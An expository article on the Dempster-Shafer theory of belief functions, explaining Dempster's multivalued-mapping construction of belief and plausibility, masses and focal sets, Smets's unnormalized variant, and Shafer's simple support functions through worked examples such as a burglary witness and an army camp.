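# Dempster's Construction of Belief from a Multivalued Mapping, and Shafer's Simple Support Functions

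## Belief, evidence and ignorance: the background

The Dempster-Shafer theory, or theory of belief functions, is a mathematical framework for reasoning from uncertain or incomplete evidence. It assigns two numbers to a proposition, where ordinary probability assigns one. The lower number, the degree of belief, measures how much of the evidence establishes the proposition, and the upper number, the plausibility, measures how much of the evidence is compatible with it. Arthur Dempster, a statistician at Harvard, worked out the construction in the 1960s to draw conclusions from samples. Glenn Shafer learned it from him and in 1976 recast it as a general theory of evidence that also covers testimony and clues. Engineers and computer scientists have since adopted it, and *Introduction to the theory of belief functions* (Pichon, 2025) lists information fusion, risk analysis, medicine and climate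 change among its applications.

Dempster produced the two numbers with a multivalued mapping, a rule that links each state of an information source to a set of possible answers instead of a single one. The simplest evidence of this kind supports one proposition to some degree and no more specific proposition. Shafer called the result a simple support function and made it the smallest unit of his theory.

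### Questions, answers and propositions

The theory starts from a question with a finite set of possible answers, exactly one of which is true. This set is the question space, Θ. *Classic Works of the Dempster-Shafer Theory of Belief Functions* (Yager and Liu, 2007) gives the example of a bank burglary with three suspects, where Θ = {Tony, Smith, Dick}. A proposition is a subset of Θ, and it is true exactly when it contains the true answer. For example, "The burglar is Tony or Dick" is the subset {Tony, Dick}.

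Logical operations on propositions then become operations on sets. Negating a proposition takes its complement, "and" is intersection, "or" is union, and one proposition implies another when its set is a subset of the other's. Three answers give 2³ = 8 subsets, including the empty set ∅, which is certainly false because it contains no answer, and Θ itself, which is certainly true. *Computational Methods for a Mathematical Theory of Evidence* (Barnett, 1981) uses the example of a die, which has six answers and therefore 2⁶ = 64 propositions, such as "the number is even", or {2, 4, 6}.

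We can choose how finely to divide the possible answers, but the list must be detailed enough to express the evidence. Shafer (2016), in *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence turns 40*, imagines Sherlock Holmes with evidence that a burglary was an inside job. If Holmes's list of answers does not separate insiders from outsiders, he cannot use it to represent what he has learned.

An ordinary probability distribution P shares out a total of 1 among the answers, and its central rule is additivity:

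P(A ∪ B) = P(A) + P(B), whenever A and B have no answer in common.

The numbers on the single answers therefore fix everything else. If Tony has probability 0.5, Smith 0.3 and Dick 0.2, then {Tony, Dick} must have 0.7. Apply the rule to a proposition A and its complement, which together make up Θ, and it gives

P(A) + P(not-A) = 1.

The proportions of a whole add up to one, so if three balls in ten are red, seven in ten are some other colour. Shafer found this rule convincing for frequencies and objective chances but not for degrees of belief.

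### What additivity does to ignorance

Under this equation, a person cannot withhold belief from A without giving it to not-A. Suppose someone has tossed one coin several thousand times and seen heads on half the tosses, while a second coin has just come out of a stranger's pocket and might be bent or have two heads. Asked for the probability of heads, a person who must divide 1 between heads and tails, and has no reason to favour either, answers 0.5 for both coins, even though there is a good deal of evenly balanced evidence about the first and none about the second. Yager and Liu hold that 0.5 is right only for someone who knows that the coin is fair.

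The same thing happens when evidence is withdrawn. Suppose a friend gives Smith an alibi and then admits that he mixed up the dates. Belief in Smith's innocence ought to fall. Under additivity, belief in his guilt must then rise by the same amount, although nobody has found any evidence against him. Shafer (1976), in *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence*, made the general objection that an additive calculus cannot represent the difference between lack of belief and disbelief.

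Bayesians represent a person's uncertainty by a single additive distribution and revise it as evidence arrives. Their answer to the alibi is that the probability of guilt goes back to its value before the friend spoke. That is correct, but it assumes a probability held before any evidence, which the alibi does not help anyone find. The usual method is to give every possible answer the same probability, but the result depends on how the answers are listed. If the question is which of the three suspects did it, each gets 1/3, so "someone other than Smith" gets 2/3. If the question is only whether it was Smith or someone else, "someone else" gets 1/2, although the evidence is the same.

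A more careful Bayesian can distinguish the two coins by assigning probabilities to the possible values of each coin's bias, its long-run share of heads. For the well-tested coin she is nearly sure of the bias, so ten heads in a row hardly move her from 0.5. For the stranger's coin she spreads her probability evenly over all possible biases. She again starts at 0.5, but ten heads in ten tosses raise her probability of heads on the next toss to 11/12, or about 0.92. The Bayesian approach can therefore represent the difference between balance and ignorance, but she still has to choose a distribution over the biases. An even spread over the square of the bias seems to express ignorance equally well, yet it gives the first toss a probability of 2/3 of landing heads.

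Belief functions give up the equation instead. Writing Bel(A) for the degree of belief in A, the theory requires only that

Bel(A) + Bel(not-A) ≤ 1,

and whatever is missing from 1 stays uncommitted. Complete ignorance is then Bel(A) = 0 and Bel(not-A) = 0 for every proposition except ∅ and Θ, and this holds however one lists the answers. When the friend withdraws the alibi, belief in Smith's innocence drops to what the other evidence supports, and belief in his guilt need not move. Barnett saw this as an alternative for cases of incomplete knowledge. A Bayesian who is ignorant has to overcommit, he argued, but where the information needed for a full probability distribution does exist, he knew of no method that worked as well as the Bayesian one.

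### Probabilities for one question, beliefs about another

Giving up additivity does not settle how to assign degrees of belief. Dempster's idea was to derive degrees of belief about a question without probabilities from the ordinary probabilities for a related question.

In the burglary example, a witness, Mrs Johnson, lives near the bank and reports that she saw a big person there around the time of the crime. Tony and Dick are big and Smith is not. Nobody has a probability distribution over the suspects, but given her eyesight, 0.6 is a reasonable probability that her report is reliable. If it is reliable, the burglar is Tony or Dick. Otherwise it carries no information, and the burglar could be any of the three.

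Three symbols record this. The state space X is the set of states that do have probabilities, here {reliable, unreliable}. The source probability μ is the distribution over them, here 0.6 and 0.4. The multivalued mapping Γ gives each state x the subset Γ(x) of answers compatible with it:

- Γ(reliable) = {Tony, Dick}
- Γ(unreliable) = {Tony, Smith, Dick} = Θ

The three together make up a source, which represents one body of evidence. The belief Bel(A) is the share of probability on states for which the answer must be in A, and the plausibility Pl(A) is the share on states for which it could be in A, so Pl(A) = 1 − Bel(not-A).

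Mrs Johnson's report therefore gives Bel({Tony, Dick}) = 0.6 and Bel({Smith}) = 0. The remaining 0.4 does not support Smith's guilt, because her being unreliable is no evidence against him, but it leaves his guilt possible, so Pl({Smith}) = 0.4. For Tony alone, belief and plausibility are as far apart as possible. Bel({Tony}) = 0 because nothing she said favours him over Dick, and Pl({Tony}) = 1 because nothing she said counts against him.

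The idea that evidence can support a claim without supporting its opposite is much older than Dempster-Shafer theory. In *Ars Conjectandi* (1713), Jakob Bernoulli considered Gracchus, who turns pale when questioned about a stabbing. As Yager and Liu retell the case, his pallor proves guilt if it comes from a guilty conscience, but it can also come from fear, cold, anger or melancholy, and then it does not prove innocence. Bernoulli called such evidence pure, as opposed to mixed evidence, which supports a claim with some probability and its opposite with the remaining probability.

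Dempster's 1968 paper gives an example with support both for and against an assertion. A map shows land and water, but only 0.80 of its area is visible, and 0.30 of the visible part is water. Someone picks a point at random from the whole map. It falls on visible water with probability 0.80 × 0.30 = 0.24 and on visible land with probability 0.56. The hidden 0.20 could be either, so the assertion that the point falls on water has belief 0.24 and plausibility 0.44. In *Statistical Inference from a Dempster-Shafer Perspective* (2010), Dempster preferred to report such results as a triple (p, q, r), where p is the probability for an assertion, q the probability against it, and r the probability of "don't know". The following table gives the cases so far in that form.

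| Evidence | Proposition A | Bel(A), or p | Bel(not-A), or q | Uncommitted, or r | Pl(A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-tested fair coin | Heads | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Stranger's coin | Heads | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Mrs Johnson's report | Tony or Dick | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Dempster's map | Water | 0.24 | 0.56 | 0.20 | 0.44 |

The first row is ordinary probability, a special case of the new calculus. When Γ sends every state to a single answer, no probability is left uncommitted, so Bel and Pl coincide and are additive.

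One step in the witness example is questionable. The 0.6 was a judgement of Mrs Johnson's reliability made before anyone weighed what she said, but the construction still uses it afterwards. Dempster adopted this step from Ronald Fisher, and much of the later dispute is about this step.

### Symbols in the literature

Notation and terminology vary by author. In *Upper and Lower Probabilities Induced by a Multivalued Mapping*, Dempster (1967) wrote S for the question space and used the terms "lower probability" and "upper probability". Shafer changed these terms because he wanted to keep "probability" for objective chances.

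| Term | Symbol | Dempster, 1967 | Shafer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question space | Θ | S | Θ, the "frame of discernment" |
| State space | X | X | Left implicit in the 1976 book |
| Source probability | μ | μ | Left implicit in the 1976 book |
| Multivalued mapping | Γ | Γ | Left implicit in the 1976 book |
| Belief | Bel(A) | P∗(A), star below: lower probability | Bel(A), degree of belief |
| Plausibility | Pl(A) | P\*(A), star above: upper probability | P\*(A) at first, later Pl(A) |

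The letters S and X cause most of the confusion. Dempster writes X for the space that carries the probabilities and S for the space of possible answers. Yager and Liu use S for the first space when they retell his construction. Pichon, like many current authors, writes Ω for the first space and X for the unknown answer itself.

### From Fisher to "Dempster-Shafer"

Dempster's construction grew out of a debate over how to reason from a sample to an unknown quantity, or parameter, such as the bias of a coin. The Bayesian method needs a prior, a probability distribution for the parameter before the data come in. The statistician Ronald Fisher criticised this requirement for much of his career. In 1930 he proposed the fiducial argument, which in certain models turns the probabilities of the observations into a distribution for the parameter without a prior. Critics objected that it gave incompatible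 answers to the same problem, but Fisher defended it until his death in 1962.

Fisher's fiducial argument also failed for discrete data, even for yes-or-no outcomes, as he recognised. For example, let u be a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and let a coin with bias θ land heads whenever u is no larger than θ. A head reveals only that θ is at least u, so each u is compatible with a whole interval of biases, whereas with a suitable continuous measurement each u would match exactly one value of θ. In 1957 Fisher suggested that intervals might be the proper form of conclusion in such cases. Shafer reports that the article was so unclear that Dempster took little guidance from it, despite trying several times to read it.

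Dempster finished his doctorate at Princeton in 1956 and moved to Harvard in 1958. Around 1960 he began to look for a version of Fisher's reasoning that would cover yes-or-no samples, accepting that it would give intervals. His 1966 paper gave the first worked model, for samples from a population with two or more categories. His 1967 paper set out the general construction and a rule for combining independent sources. In 1968 he showed that Bayesian inference is the special case in which the analyst supplies a full prior, and that upper and lower probabilities appear when the prior is missing.

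Few statisticians took up Dempster's ideas. He says this was because older methods already served his examples reasonably well, and because his calculations were heavier than Bayesian ones, which were themselves beyond the computers of the 1960s. He supervised several doctoral theses in those years, but none of the students went on to make formal use of the ideas.

As a doctoral student, Shafer attended Dempster's course on statistical inference at Harvard in the spring of 1971 and began studying Dempster's papers intensively that summer. When he returned to Princeton in the autumn, Geoffrey Watson suggested that he give a talk on them. Shafer's interest soon moved from sampling to the calculus itself, which he thought would suit evidence of any kind. His dissertation, submitted in May 1973, renamed Dempster's lower probabilities "degrees of belief" and gave axioms for them. His 1976 book,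 *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence*, starts from belief functions on finite question spaces and keeps the source in the background.

By Shafer's account, his book succeeded for reasons he had not planned. It began as an article explaining a conjecture about the weight of evidence and grew into a book, but few readers noticed the conjecture. They took up the ideas in the opening chapters, which challenged Bayesian orthodoxy and represented ignorance by assigning zero belief to both sides of a question.

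Shafer credits the name to Jeffrey Barnett, who headed a section of his 1981 conference paper on artificial intelligence "The Dempster-Shafer Theory". Barnett wanted a sound way for expert systems, programs that reason from specialists' knowledge, to weigh conflicting evidence. His main obstacle was how many numbers a belief function can need. A probability distribution over n answers takes n − 1 numbers, while a belief function can take 2ⁿ − 2. For twenty answers, the distribution takes 19 numbers and the belief function up to 1,048,574. Barnett showed that computing time grows only in proportion to n if each item of evidence confirms or denies a single answer.

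Textbooks on artificial intelligence quickly adopted the theory, but most statisticians did not, as Dempster and Shafer conceded in their joint foreword to Yager and Liu's collection. They added that people were still asking the same questions as in the 1980s, above all how to tell whether two bodies of evidence are independent, and that there was still no agreement on how to interpret the theory.

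## How a multivalued mapping turns probability into belief

Mrs Johnson's report had only two states, so it was easy to see which of them guaranteed that the answer lay in a given proposition. Dempster's definitions extend the same reasoning to any number of states and any mapping, including mappings that leave some states with no possible answer.

A slightly larger example makes the definitions easier to follow. Smets (2013), in *The Transferable Belief Model and Other Interpretations of Dempster-Shafer's Model*, describes an army camp with three posts, exactly one of which has a guard. An officer picks one of three soldiers at random, each with probability 1/3. Soldier 1 always goes to post 1 or post 2, soldier 2 may go to any post, and soldier 3 always goes to post 1. An attacker knows the soldiers' habits and the officer's method, but not who is on duty, and wants to know which post has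 the guard. The state space is the set of soldiers, the question space is Θ = {1, 2, 3}, and the mapping is:

- Γ(soldier 1) = {1, 2}
- Γ(soldier 2) = {1, 2, 3}
- Γ(soldier 3) = {1}

### Dempster's definitions

The set Γ(x) is the image of the state x. For each proposition A, Dempster collects states in two ways:

- In(A) contains the states whose image is nonempty and lies inside A.
- Meet(A) contains the states whose image has at least one answer in common with A.

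Let N be the set of all states with a nonempty image. Belief and plausibility are then

Bel(A) = μ(In(A)) / μ(N)

Pl(A) = μ(Meet(A)) / μ(N)

provided that μ(N) is not zero. Readers who turn to the 1967 paper will find the proposition under the letter T, with T∗ (star below) for In(T), T\* (star above) for Meet(T), and S\* for N.

Every soldier in the camp has a nonempty image, so μ(N) = 1 and dividing by it changes nothing. For the proposition that the guard is at post 1, only soldier 3 has an image inside {1}, so Bel({1}) = 1/3. All three images contain post 1, so Pl({1}) = 1. For post 2, no image lies inside {2} and two images contain it, so the belief is 0 and the plausibility is 2/3. For {1, 2}, the images of soldiers 1 and 3 lie inside, so the belief is 2/3, and the plausibility is 1.

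### Why belief is a minimum and plausibility a maximum

Dempster thought of the construction as a transfer of probability from states to answers. A state's image is the set of answers its probability may go to. Soldier 3's probability of one third can only go to post 1, while soldier 1's may go to post 1, to post 2, or partly to each.

However one makes the transfer, A receives all the probability in In(A), because those states have no answers outside A. A need not receive more, since every other state in N has at least one answer outside A and could send all its probability there. Bel(A) is therefore the smallest amount A can receive. A state can send probability into A only if its image contains an answer in A, and every such state could send all its probability there. Pl(A) is therefore the largest amount A can receive.

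Smets obtains the same minimum algebraically. Suppose that soldier 1, when on duty, chooses post 1 with some unknown probability h₁, and soldier 2 does so with unknown probability h₂. The probability that the guard is at post 1 is then

(1/3)h₁ + (1/3)h₂ + 1/3.

Setting both unknowns to 0 gives Bel({1}) = 1/3, and setting both to 1 gives Pl({1}) = 1. The derivation treats the probabilities h₁ and h₂ as real but unknown, and whether one may assume they exist is disputed.

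Different propositions generally cannot all reach their largest values at the same time. Post 1 reaches its maximum of 1 only if soldiers 1 and 2 both go there, but post 2 reaches its maximum of 2/3 only if they both go to post 2. This is why the plausibilities of the three posts, 1, 2/3 and 1/3, add up to 2.

Dempster also described Γ(x) as a random set, because a random draw of x produces a random subset of the answers. Once the empty images are removed, Bel(A) is the probability that this subset lies inside A, and Pl(A) is the probability that it meets A. Many current authors start from this description, including Cuzzolin (2026) in *Statistical inference with belief functions*. Denœux (2021), in *Uncertainty Analysis using Belief Functions*, finds the term misleading for evidence because, in his view, chance determines what the evidence means rather than which answer is true. Drawing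 a handful of marbles from a bag does select a set at random, but in a murder inquiry the true answer is one person, and nobody assumes that this person was chosen at random.

### Belief in a proposition and plausibility of its negation

Take any state with a nonempty image. Either the image contains an answer in A, or all its answers lie outside A, and both cannot hold at once. So every state in N belongs to exactly one of Meet(A) and In(not-A), and

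μ(Meet(A)) + μ(In(not-A)) = μ(N).

Dividing by μ(N) gives Pl(A) = 1 − Bel(not-A). A proposition is plausible to the extent that the evidence does not establish its negation, so the beliefs in all propositions determine all the plausibilities. In the camp, Pl({3}) = 1 − Bel({1, 2}) = 1 − 2/3 = 1/3, which is soldier 2's share.

The definition of In(A) must require a nonempty image. The empty set is a subset of every set, so without this condition a state with no possible answer would count as support for both A and not-A. The condition also ensures that belief never exceeds plausibility, because a nonempty image that lies inside A also meets A.

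### When each state has only one answer

The definitions reduce to ordinary probability when every image contains exactly one answer, because an image then lies inside A whenever it meets A, and two propositions with no answer in common are supported by different states. Such a mapping is an ordinary random variable, a function that gives one value for each outcome.

Suppes and Zanotti (1977), in *On Using Random Relations to Generate Upper and Lower Probabilities*, show what changes when the function becomes multivalued. Someone tosses two fair coins, one new and one badly worn, and an observer counts the heads. The four outcomes have probability 1/4 each. An observer who reads both coins correctly counts 0, 1 or 2 heads with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Now suppose the observer always reads the new coin correctly but may misread the worn one. If the new coin shows heads, the count is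 1 or 2, and if it shows tails, the count is 0 or 1.

| Count | Probability, both coins read correctly | Bel, worn coin unreliable | Pl, worn coin unreliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/2 |

The coins are as random as before, and the gap between belief and plausibility arises only because an outcome no longer determines the observer's count. Suppes and Zanotti point out that a strict Bayesian would close the gap by assigning a probability to misreading the worn coin, which turns the mapping back into a function. They thought it better in many situations to leave the gap open, because not every source of error has to have a probability distribution.

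### Mass and focal sets

In the coin example two outcomes share the image {1, 2} and two share {0, 1}. Belief and plausibility depend only on the total probability behind each image, so we can pool such states. The mass of a nonempty proposition A is the share of probability on states whose image is exactly A:

m(A) = μ({x : Γ(x) = A}) / μ(N), with m(∅) = 0.

The propositions with positive mass are the focal sets. Each state in N has exactly one image, so the masses add up to 1. The coin example has two focal sets, {0, 1} and {1, 2}, with mass 1/2 each.

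A state belongs to In(A) exactly when its image is one of the nonempty subsets of A, and to Meet(A) exactly when its image overlaps A. Grouping the states by their images therefore gives

Bel(A) = the sum of m(B) over all subsets B of A

Pl(A) = the sum of m(B) over all B that have an answer in common with A.

The difference Pl(A) − Bel(A) is the mass on focal sets that have answers both inside and outside A.

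The mass m(A) measures the support for exactly A and for nothing more specific, while Bel(A) also includes the support for subsets of A. In the camp, m({1, 2}) = 1/3, soldier 1's share alone, but Bel({1, 2}) = 2/3, because soldier 3's presence at post 1 also makes "post 1 or post 2" true. Denœux explains mass with a story from Shafer. A sender knows a true statement of the form "the answer is in A", picks a code at random from a list, and transmits the statement in that code. The receiver knows the list and the probability of each code but not which one the sender used, so he decodes the message with every code and gets a set of answers from each. The mass m(A) is the chance that the original statement was "the answer is in A".

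Every list of masses comes from some source. To build one, take one state for each focal set, give it that focal set's mass as its probability, and map it to that focal set. Dempster made the same point about his own numbers, for which he used subscripts of zeros and ones. With three answers s₁, s₂ and s₃, he wrote p₁₁₀ for the probability of states whose image is {s₁, s₂}, and p₀₀₀ for the probability of states with an empty image. Any eight nonnegative numbers that add up to 1 will serve, as long as p₀₀₀ is less than 1. In this notation the plausibility of s₁ is

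(p₁₀₀ + p₁₁₀ + p₁₀₁ + p₁₁₁) / (1 − p₀₀₀),

and its belief is p₁₀₀ / (1 − p₀₀₀). The masses also follow from the beliefs, by a formula that Shafer's axioms bring in.

### The map in terms of masses

The map of land and water in Dempster's *A Generalization of Bayesian Inference* (1968, reprinted 2008) is a good test of these definitions because it has infinitely many states but only three images. The states are the points of the map, and the source probability is uniform, so the probability of a region is its share of the area. The question space is Θ = {water, land}. A visible water point has the image {water}, a visible land point has the image {land}, and a hidden point has the image Θ. The masses are therefore the shares of area calculated earlier, m({water}) = 0.24, m({land}) = 0.56 and m(Θ) = 0.20. Adding them up as above again puts water between 0.24 and 0.44, and puts land between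 0.56 and 0.76.

If a share h of the hidden area is water, the chance that a random point falls on water is 0.24 + 0.20h. Nothing in the description supports assuming that the hidden area has the same share of water as the visible area, 0.30, which would make the answer exactly 0.30. A cartographer might have left out just the lakes, or just the desert. Dempster treated the hidden area as total ignorance. He allowed information about it from elsewhere, provided that it was expressed as a separate source and combined with the first by his rule.

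### States with no possible answer

Neither the map example nor the camp example has a state with an empty image. Dempster noted that he could have excluded such states from the start, but he kept them because they appear when someone rules out an answer or combines two sources.

Suppose the attacker sees that post 1 is empty. Each image loses post 1, so soldier 1 now has the image {2}, soldier 2 has {2, 3}, and soldier 3, who goes only to post 1, has the empty set. Since the camp has a guard, soldier 3 cannot be on duty. Dempster removes him, along with his probability of 1/3, and divides the remaining probabilities by their total, 2/3, which gives soldiers 1 and 2 a probability of 1/2 each. Then Bel({2}) = 1/2 and Pl({2}) = 1, while Bel({3}) = 0 and Pl({3}) = 1/2.

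This is ordinary conditional probability on the state space, with the old distribution conditioned on x being in N. It assumes that the list of answers is complete, so that one of them is true, and that the mapping is correct, so that a state with an empty image is impossible. It also leaves the ratios between the probabilities of the remaining states unchanged. One could object that post 1 would be empty more often with soldier 2 on duty than with soldier 1. The philosopher Isaac Levi attacked Dempster's way of conditioning for leaving the source's probabilities unchanged in this way.

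### An example with five states

The next source has every feature of the construction, including a state with an empty image. It has five states, and the question has three possible answers, Θ = {a, b, c}.

| State | Probability | Image | Mass on that image after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.3 | {a} | 0.3 / 0.8 = 0.375 |
| x₂ | 0.2 | {a, b} | 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25 |
| x₃ | 0.1 | {c} | 0.1 / 0.8 = 0.125 |
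| x₄ | 0.2 | Θ | 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25 |
| x₅ | 0.2 | ∅ | none |

The states with a nonempty image have a total probability of 0.8, so μ(N) = 0.8. Of these, only x₁ has an image inside {a}, so Bel({a}) = 0.3 / 0.8 = 0.375. The images of x₁, x₂ and x₄ all contain a, so Pl({a}) = 0.7 / 0.8 = 0.875. The same two steps give the belief and plausibility of all eight propositions.

| Proposition A | States in In(A) | Bel(A) | States in Meet(A) | Pl(A) |
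|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∅ | none | 0 | none | 0 |
| {a} | x₁ | 0.375 | x₁, x₂, x₄ | 0.875 |
| {b} | none | 0 | x₂, x₄ | 0.5 |
| {c} | x₃ | 0.125 | x₃, x₄ | 0.375 |
| {a, b} | x₁, x₂ | 0.625 | x₁, x₂, x₄ | 0.875 |
| {a, c} | x₁, x₃ | 0.5 | x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄ | 1 |
| {b, c} | x₃ | 0.125 | x₂, x₃, x₄ | 0.625 |
| Θ | x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄ | 1 | x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄ | 1 |

Each plausibility is 1 minus the belief in the complement. For {a}, that is 1 − Bel({b, c}) = 1 − 0.125.

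Belief in {a, b} is 0.625, while belief in {a} is 0.375 and belief in {b} is 0. The extra 0.25 is the mass of x₂, which establishes that the answer is a or b without favouring either. The propositions {a} and {a, b} have the same plausibility because every image that contains b also contains a. The proposition {a, c} has plausibility 1 because no image lies inside {b}, so nothing in the evidence rules {a, c} out. This does not imply strong support for {a, c}, since belief in it is only 0.5.

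### Leaving the empty set with its mass

Smets thought that the rescaling threw away information. In his own version of the theory, the transferable belief model, the 0.2 stays on the empty set. Smets (2013), in *The Nature of the Unnormalized Beliefs Encountered in the Transferable Belief Model*, defines bel(A) as the sum of the masses on the nonempty subsets of A and pl(A) as the sum of the masses on the sets that meet A, with the masses left undivided. It follows that

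bel(Θ) = pl(Θ) = 1 − m(∅)

pl(A) = bel(Θ) − bel(not-A).

Without rescaling, every number in the last table for the five states is multiplied by 0.8. Belief in {a} becomes 0.3, its plausibility becomes 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7, and belief in Θ is 0.8. Rescaling keeps the order of the propositions but changes the size of the numbers, which can matter in practice. Someone who acts only when belief reaches 0.35 would act on a after rescaling but not before.

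*Belief Functions and the Transferable Belief Model* (Smets, 2000) mentions two ways to understand the missing 0.2. On the open-world reading, the true answer may not be on the list. Suppose x₅ pointed to a fourth answer, d, that nobody had thought of. Dividing by 0.8 then shares the probability that favoured d among a, b and c, although the evidence behind it supports none of them. *About Updating* (Smets, 2013) pairs the version without rescaling with an open world and Dempster's version with a closed one, in which the list is complete.

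On the other reading, the list of possible answers is complete, and m(∅) measures how far the items of evidence contradict one another. The contradiction is total when one witness says that A is certain and another says that not-A is certain. All the probability then falls on the empty set, and Dempster's formula gives no answer because it would divide by zero. Smets's version gives m(∅) = 1 and no support for either side, which he takes as a sign that one should go back and question the two witnesses. He dates his decision to stop rescaling to a 1980 conversation with Lotfi Zadeh, the founder of fuzzy set theory, and Ronald Yager.

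Smets also gives two formal arguments against rescaling when the world is closed. The first takes pl(A) to be the most support that A could ever receive, so ruling out other answers should not raise it. Rescaling can raise it, however. If the five-state source originally mapped x₅ to {d}, the plausibility of a was 0.7, and ruling out d and rescaling lifts it to 0.875. Smets admits that this argument depends on his definition of plausibility. Someone who reads Pl(A) as the share of the still possible states that allow A has no reason to expect it to stay fixed when states are ruled out.

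His other argument concerns mixtures. Suppose a fair coin decides which of two bodies of evidence applies. If it lands heads, the evidence gives mass 0.8 to {c} and 0.2 to {a}. If it lands tails, it gives mass 1 to {b}. Then we learn that c is impossible. Smets requires the result to be the same whether we average the two bodies of evidence before or after ruling out c. Without rescaling, both orders give 0.1 to a, 0.5 to b and 0.4 to the empty set. With rescaling, averaging first gives a 0.1 / 0.6 = 1/6, while averaging last gives it 1/2. Smets proves that only the version without any redistribution meets the requirement in every case.

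The proof is sound, but the requirement is hard to accept. All the masses in this example fall on single answers, so this is an ordinary probability problem, and its correct solution is 1/6. Learning that c is impossible makes it less likely that the coin landed heads, because the evidence under heads mostly favoured c. Averaging last ignores this. Smets's requirement would therefore rule out ordinary conditional probability along with Dempster's rescaling.

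The case for keeping m(∅) as a record is stronger. Anyone who has the undivided numbers can recover Dempster's by dividing by bel(Θ), but nobody can tell from the rescaled numbers alone that 0.2 of the original probability went to the empty set. How much this matters depends on the question. Denœux observes that some lists of answers are complete by construction, such as the possible values of a temperature in kelvin, which cannot be negative. But in risk analysis, people list the scenarios they can think of, and many industrial disasters have come from scenarios nobody foresaw.

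## Simple support functions: evidence for a single proposition

Many items of evidence are simpler than the five-state source. For example, a witness may make one claim, and the only doubt is whether to trust her. Each state of such a source establishes either the claim or nothing, so the source gives a simple support function. The function's focus is the proposition that the evidence supports, and its degree of support is the total probability of the states that establish that proposition.

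### Deriving the formula

Let A be a proposition other than ∅ and Θ. Suppose that the states with image A have total probability s and the states with image Θ have the remaining 1 − s. To find the belief in a proposition B, we ask which images lie inside it. The image A does so whenever B contains every answer in A, while the image Θ lies inside B only if B is Θ itself. Therefore

- Bel(B) = 1 if B = Θ
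- Bel(B) = s if B contains A but is not Θ
- Bel(B) = 0 for every other B.

For the plausibility of B, we ask which images have an answer in common with it. Θ overlaps every nonempty proposition, so only the image A makes a difference:

- Pl(B) = 1 if B shares an answer with A
- Pl(B) = 1 − s if B is nonempty but shares no answer with A
- Pl(∅) = 0.

In terms of mass, m(A) = s and m(Θ) = 1 − s, and no other proposition has any.

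Mrs Johnson's report about the burglar has this form, with focus {Tony, Dick} and degree of support 0.6. If we add a fourth suspect, Jones, who is as small as Smith, her report illustrates every case of the formula except the empty set.

| Proposition B | Relation to the focus {Tony, Dick} | Bel(B) | Pl(B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| {Smith} | No answer in common | 0 | 0.4 |
| {Tony} | Part of the focus | 0 | 1 |
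| {Tony, Smith} | Part of the focus and another answer | 0 | 1 |
| {Tony, Dick} | The focus | 0.6 | 1 |
| {Tony, Dick, Smith} | The focus and another answer | 0.6 | 1 |
| Θ | All answers | 1 | 1 |

Belief in {Tony, Dick, Smith} is 0.6 because the proposition must be true if Tony or Dick did it. Including Smith adds no support, since the report contains no evidence that he did it.

One set, the focus, and one number, the support s, specify the whole function. To find Bel(B) or Pl(B), we only compare B with the focus, so, as Barnett pointed out, the computing time grows at most in proportion to the number of answers. A notation in the research literature is easy to misread. Pichon, in *On the Decomposition of Belief Functions into Simple Support Functions*, writes the uncommitted share 1 − s as a superscript on the focus, so a superscript of 0.4 on {Tony, Dick} means support of 0.6.

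### Betty and the fallen limb

Shafer (2016), in *Probability judgement*, illustrated the idea with his friend Betty, who tells him that a limb fell on his car. He gives probability 0.9 to her being reliable and 0.1 to her being unreliable. The question space is {limb, no limb}, and the mapping is

- Γ(reliable) = {limb}
- Γ(unreliable) = {limb, no limb}.

The focus is {limb} and s = 0.9, so the belief that a limb fell is 0.9 and the belief that no limb fell is 0. The remaining 0.1 is the probability that Betty is unreliable. It doesn't go to "no limb", as it would in ordinary probability, because an unreliable witness may still be right. It makes "no limb" possible, with plausibility 0.1, but gives no reason to believe it. The belief of 0 means only that Betty gave Shafer no reason to think that his car had escaped, not that a limb certainly fell, as a probability of 0 for "no limb" would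 mean.

In *Response to the Discussion of Belief Functions*, Shafer got the 0.9 by treating Betty as a random draw from a class of witnesses, 90% of whom had been reliable. None of the earlier witnesses had told him about a falling limb, so the frequency describes witnesses, not falling limbs. The mapping holds only for this occasion, because the next witness from that class will talk about something else. Shafer called such mappings transitory and thought they accounted for the most useful applications of belief functions.

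For a simple support function, reliability has to be a condition of the witness that guarantees the truth of her statement and whose absence leaves it open. This differs from how often she is right. If unreliable witnesses happen to be right half the time, witnesses like Betty are right in 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 95% of cases. Someone who recorded only whether their statements were true would get 0.95, and the other 0.05 would be the share of false statements, which does support "no limb". Denœux, in *Theory of belief functions*, gives the example of a witness who is drunk 20% of the time and reports that a murderer was a man. If he was sober, the murderer is one of the two men among the three suspects, so this pair gets support of 0.8. If he was drunk, he may or may not have seen correctly.

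Shafer compared evidence of this simple form to the testimony of the witnesses that the English bishop George Hooper imagined in 1699, each of whom justifies belief p in one proposition and leaves 1 − p uncommitted. We can judge any other clue by asking how reliable such a witness would have to be for her word to be equally convincing. Shafer did this for his own house in Kansas, to work out whether the part with the concrete floor or the part with the oak floor was built first. The footing under the partition between them seemed to belong to the concrete floor, and he gave support of 0.98 to the proposition that the partition stood on that floor. A neighbour thought that the building had begun as a quarry office, which suggested that the concrete part came first, but Shafer gave this only 0.08. A probability of 0.08 would count heavily against the concrete part having come first, whereas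 a degree of support of 0.08 counts slightly in favour and leaves belief in the opposite at 0. These numbers are Shafer's judgements, and someone else could choose different ones from the same clues.

### Which sources have this form

A source can have any number of states and still give a simple support function. It does so when every state of positive probability has the image A or the image Θ, leaving aside states with no possible answer. Yager and Liu use the example of someone who finds a scrap of newspaper predicting a blizzard for the next day. She regards the forecast as infallible and is 75% certain that the paper is today's. Suppose she divides the possibilities more finely:

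| State | Probability | Image |
|---|---|---|
| Today's morning edition | 0.50 | {blizzard} |
| Today's evening edition | 0.25 | {blizzard} |
| Yesterday's paper | 0.15 | {blizzard, no blizzard} |
| An older paper | 0.10 | {blizzard, no blizzard} |

The support for a blizzard is 0.50 + 0.25 = 0.75, exactly as if there were only two states.

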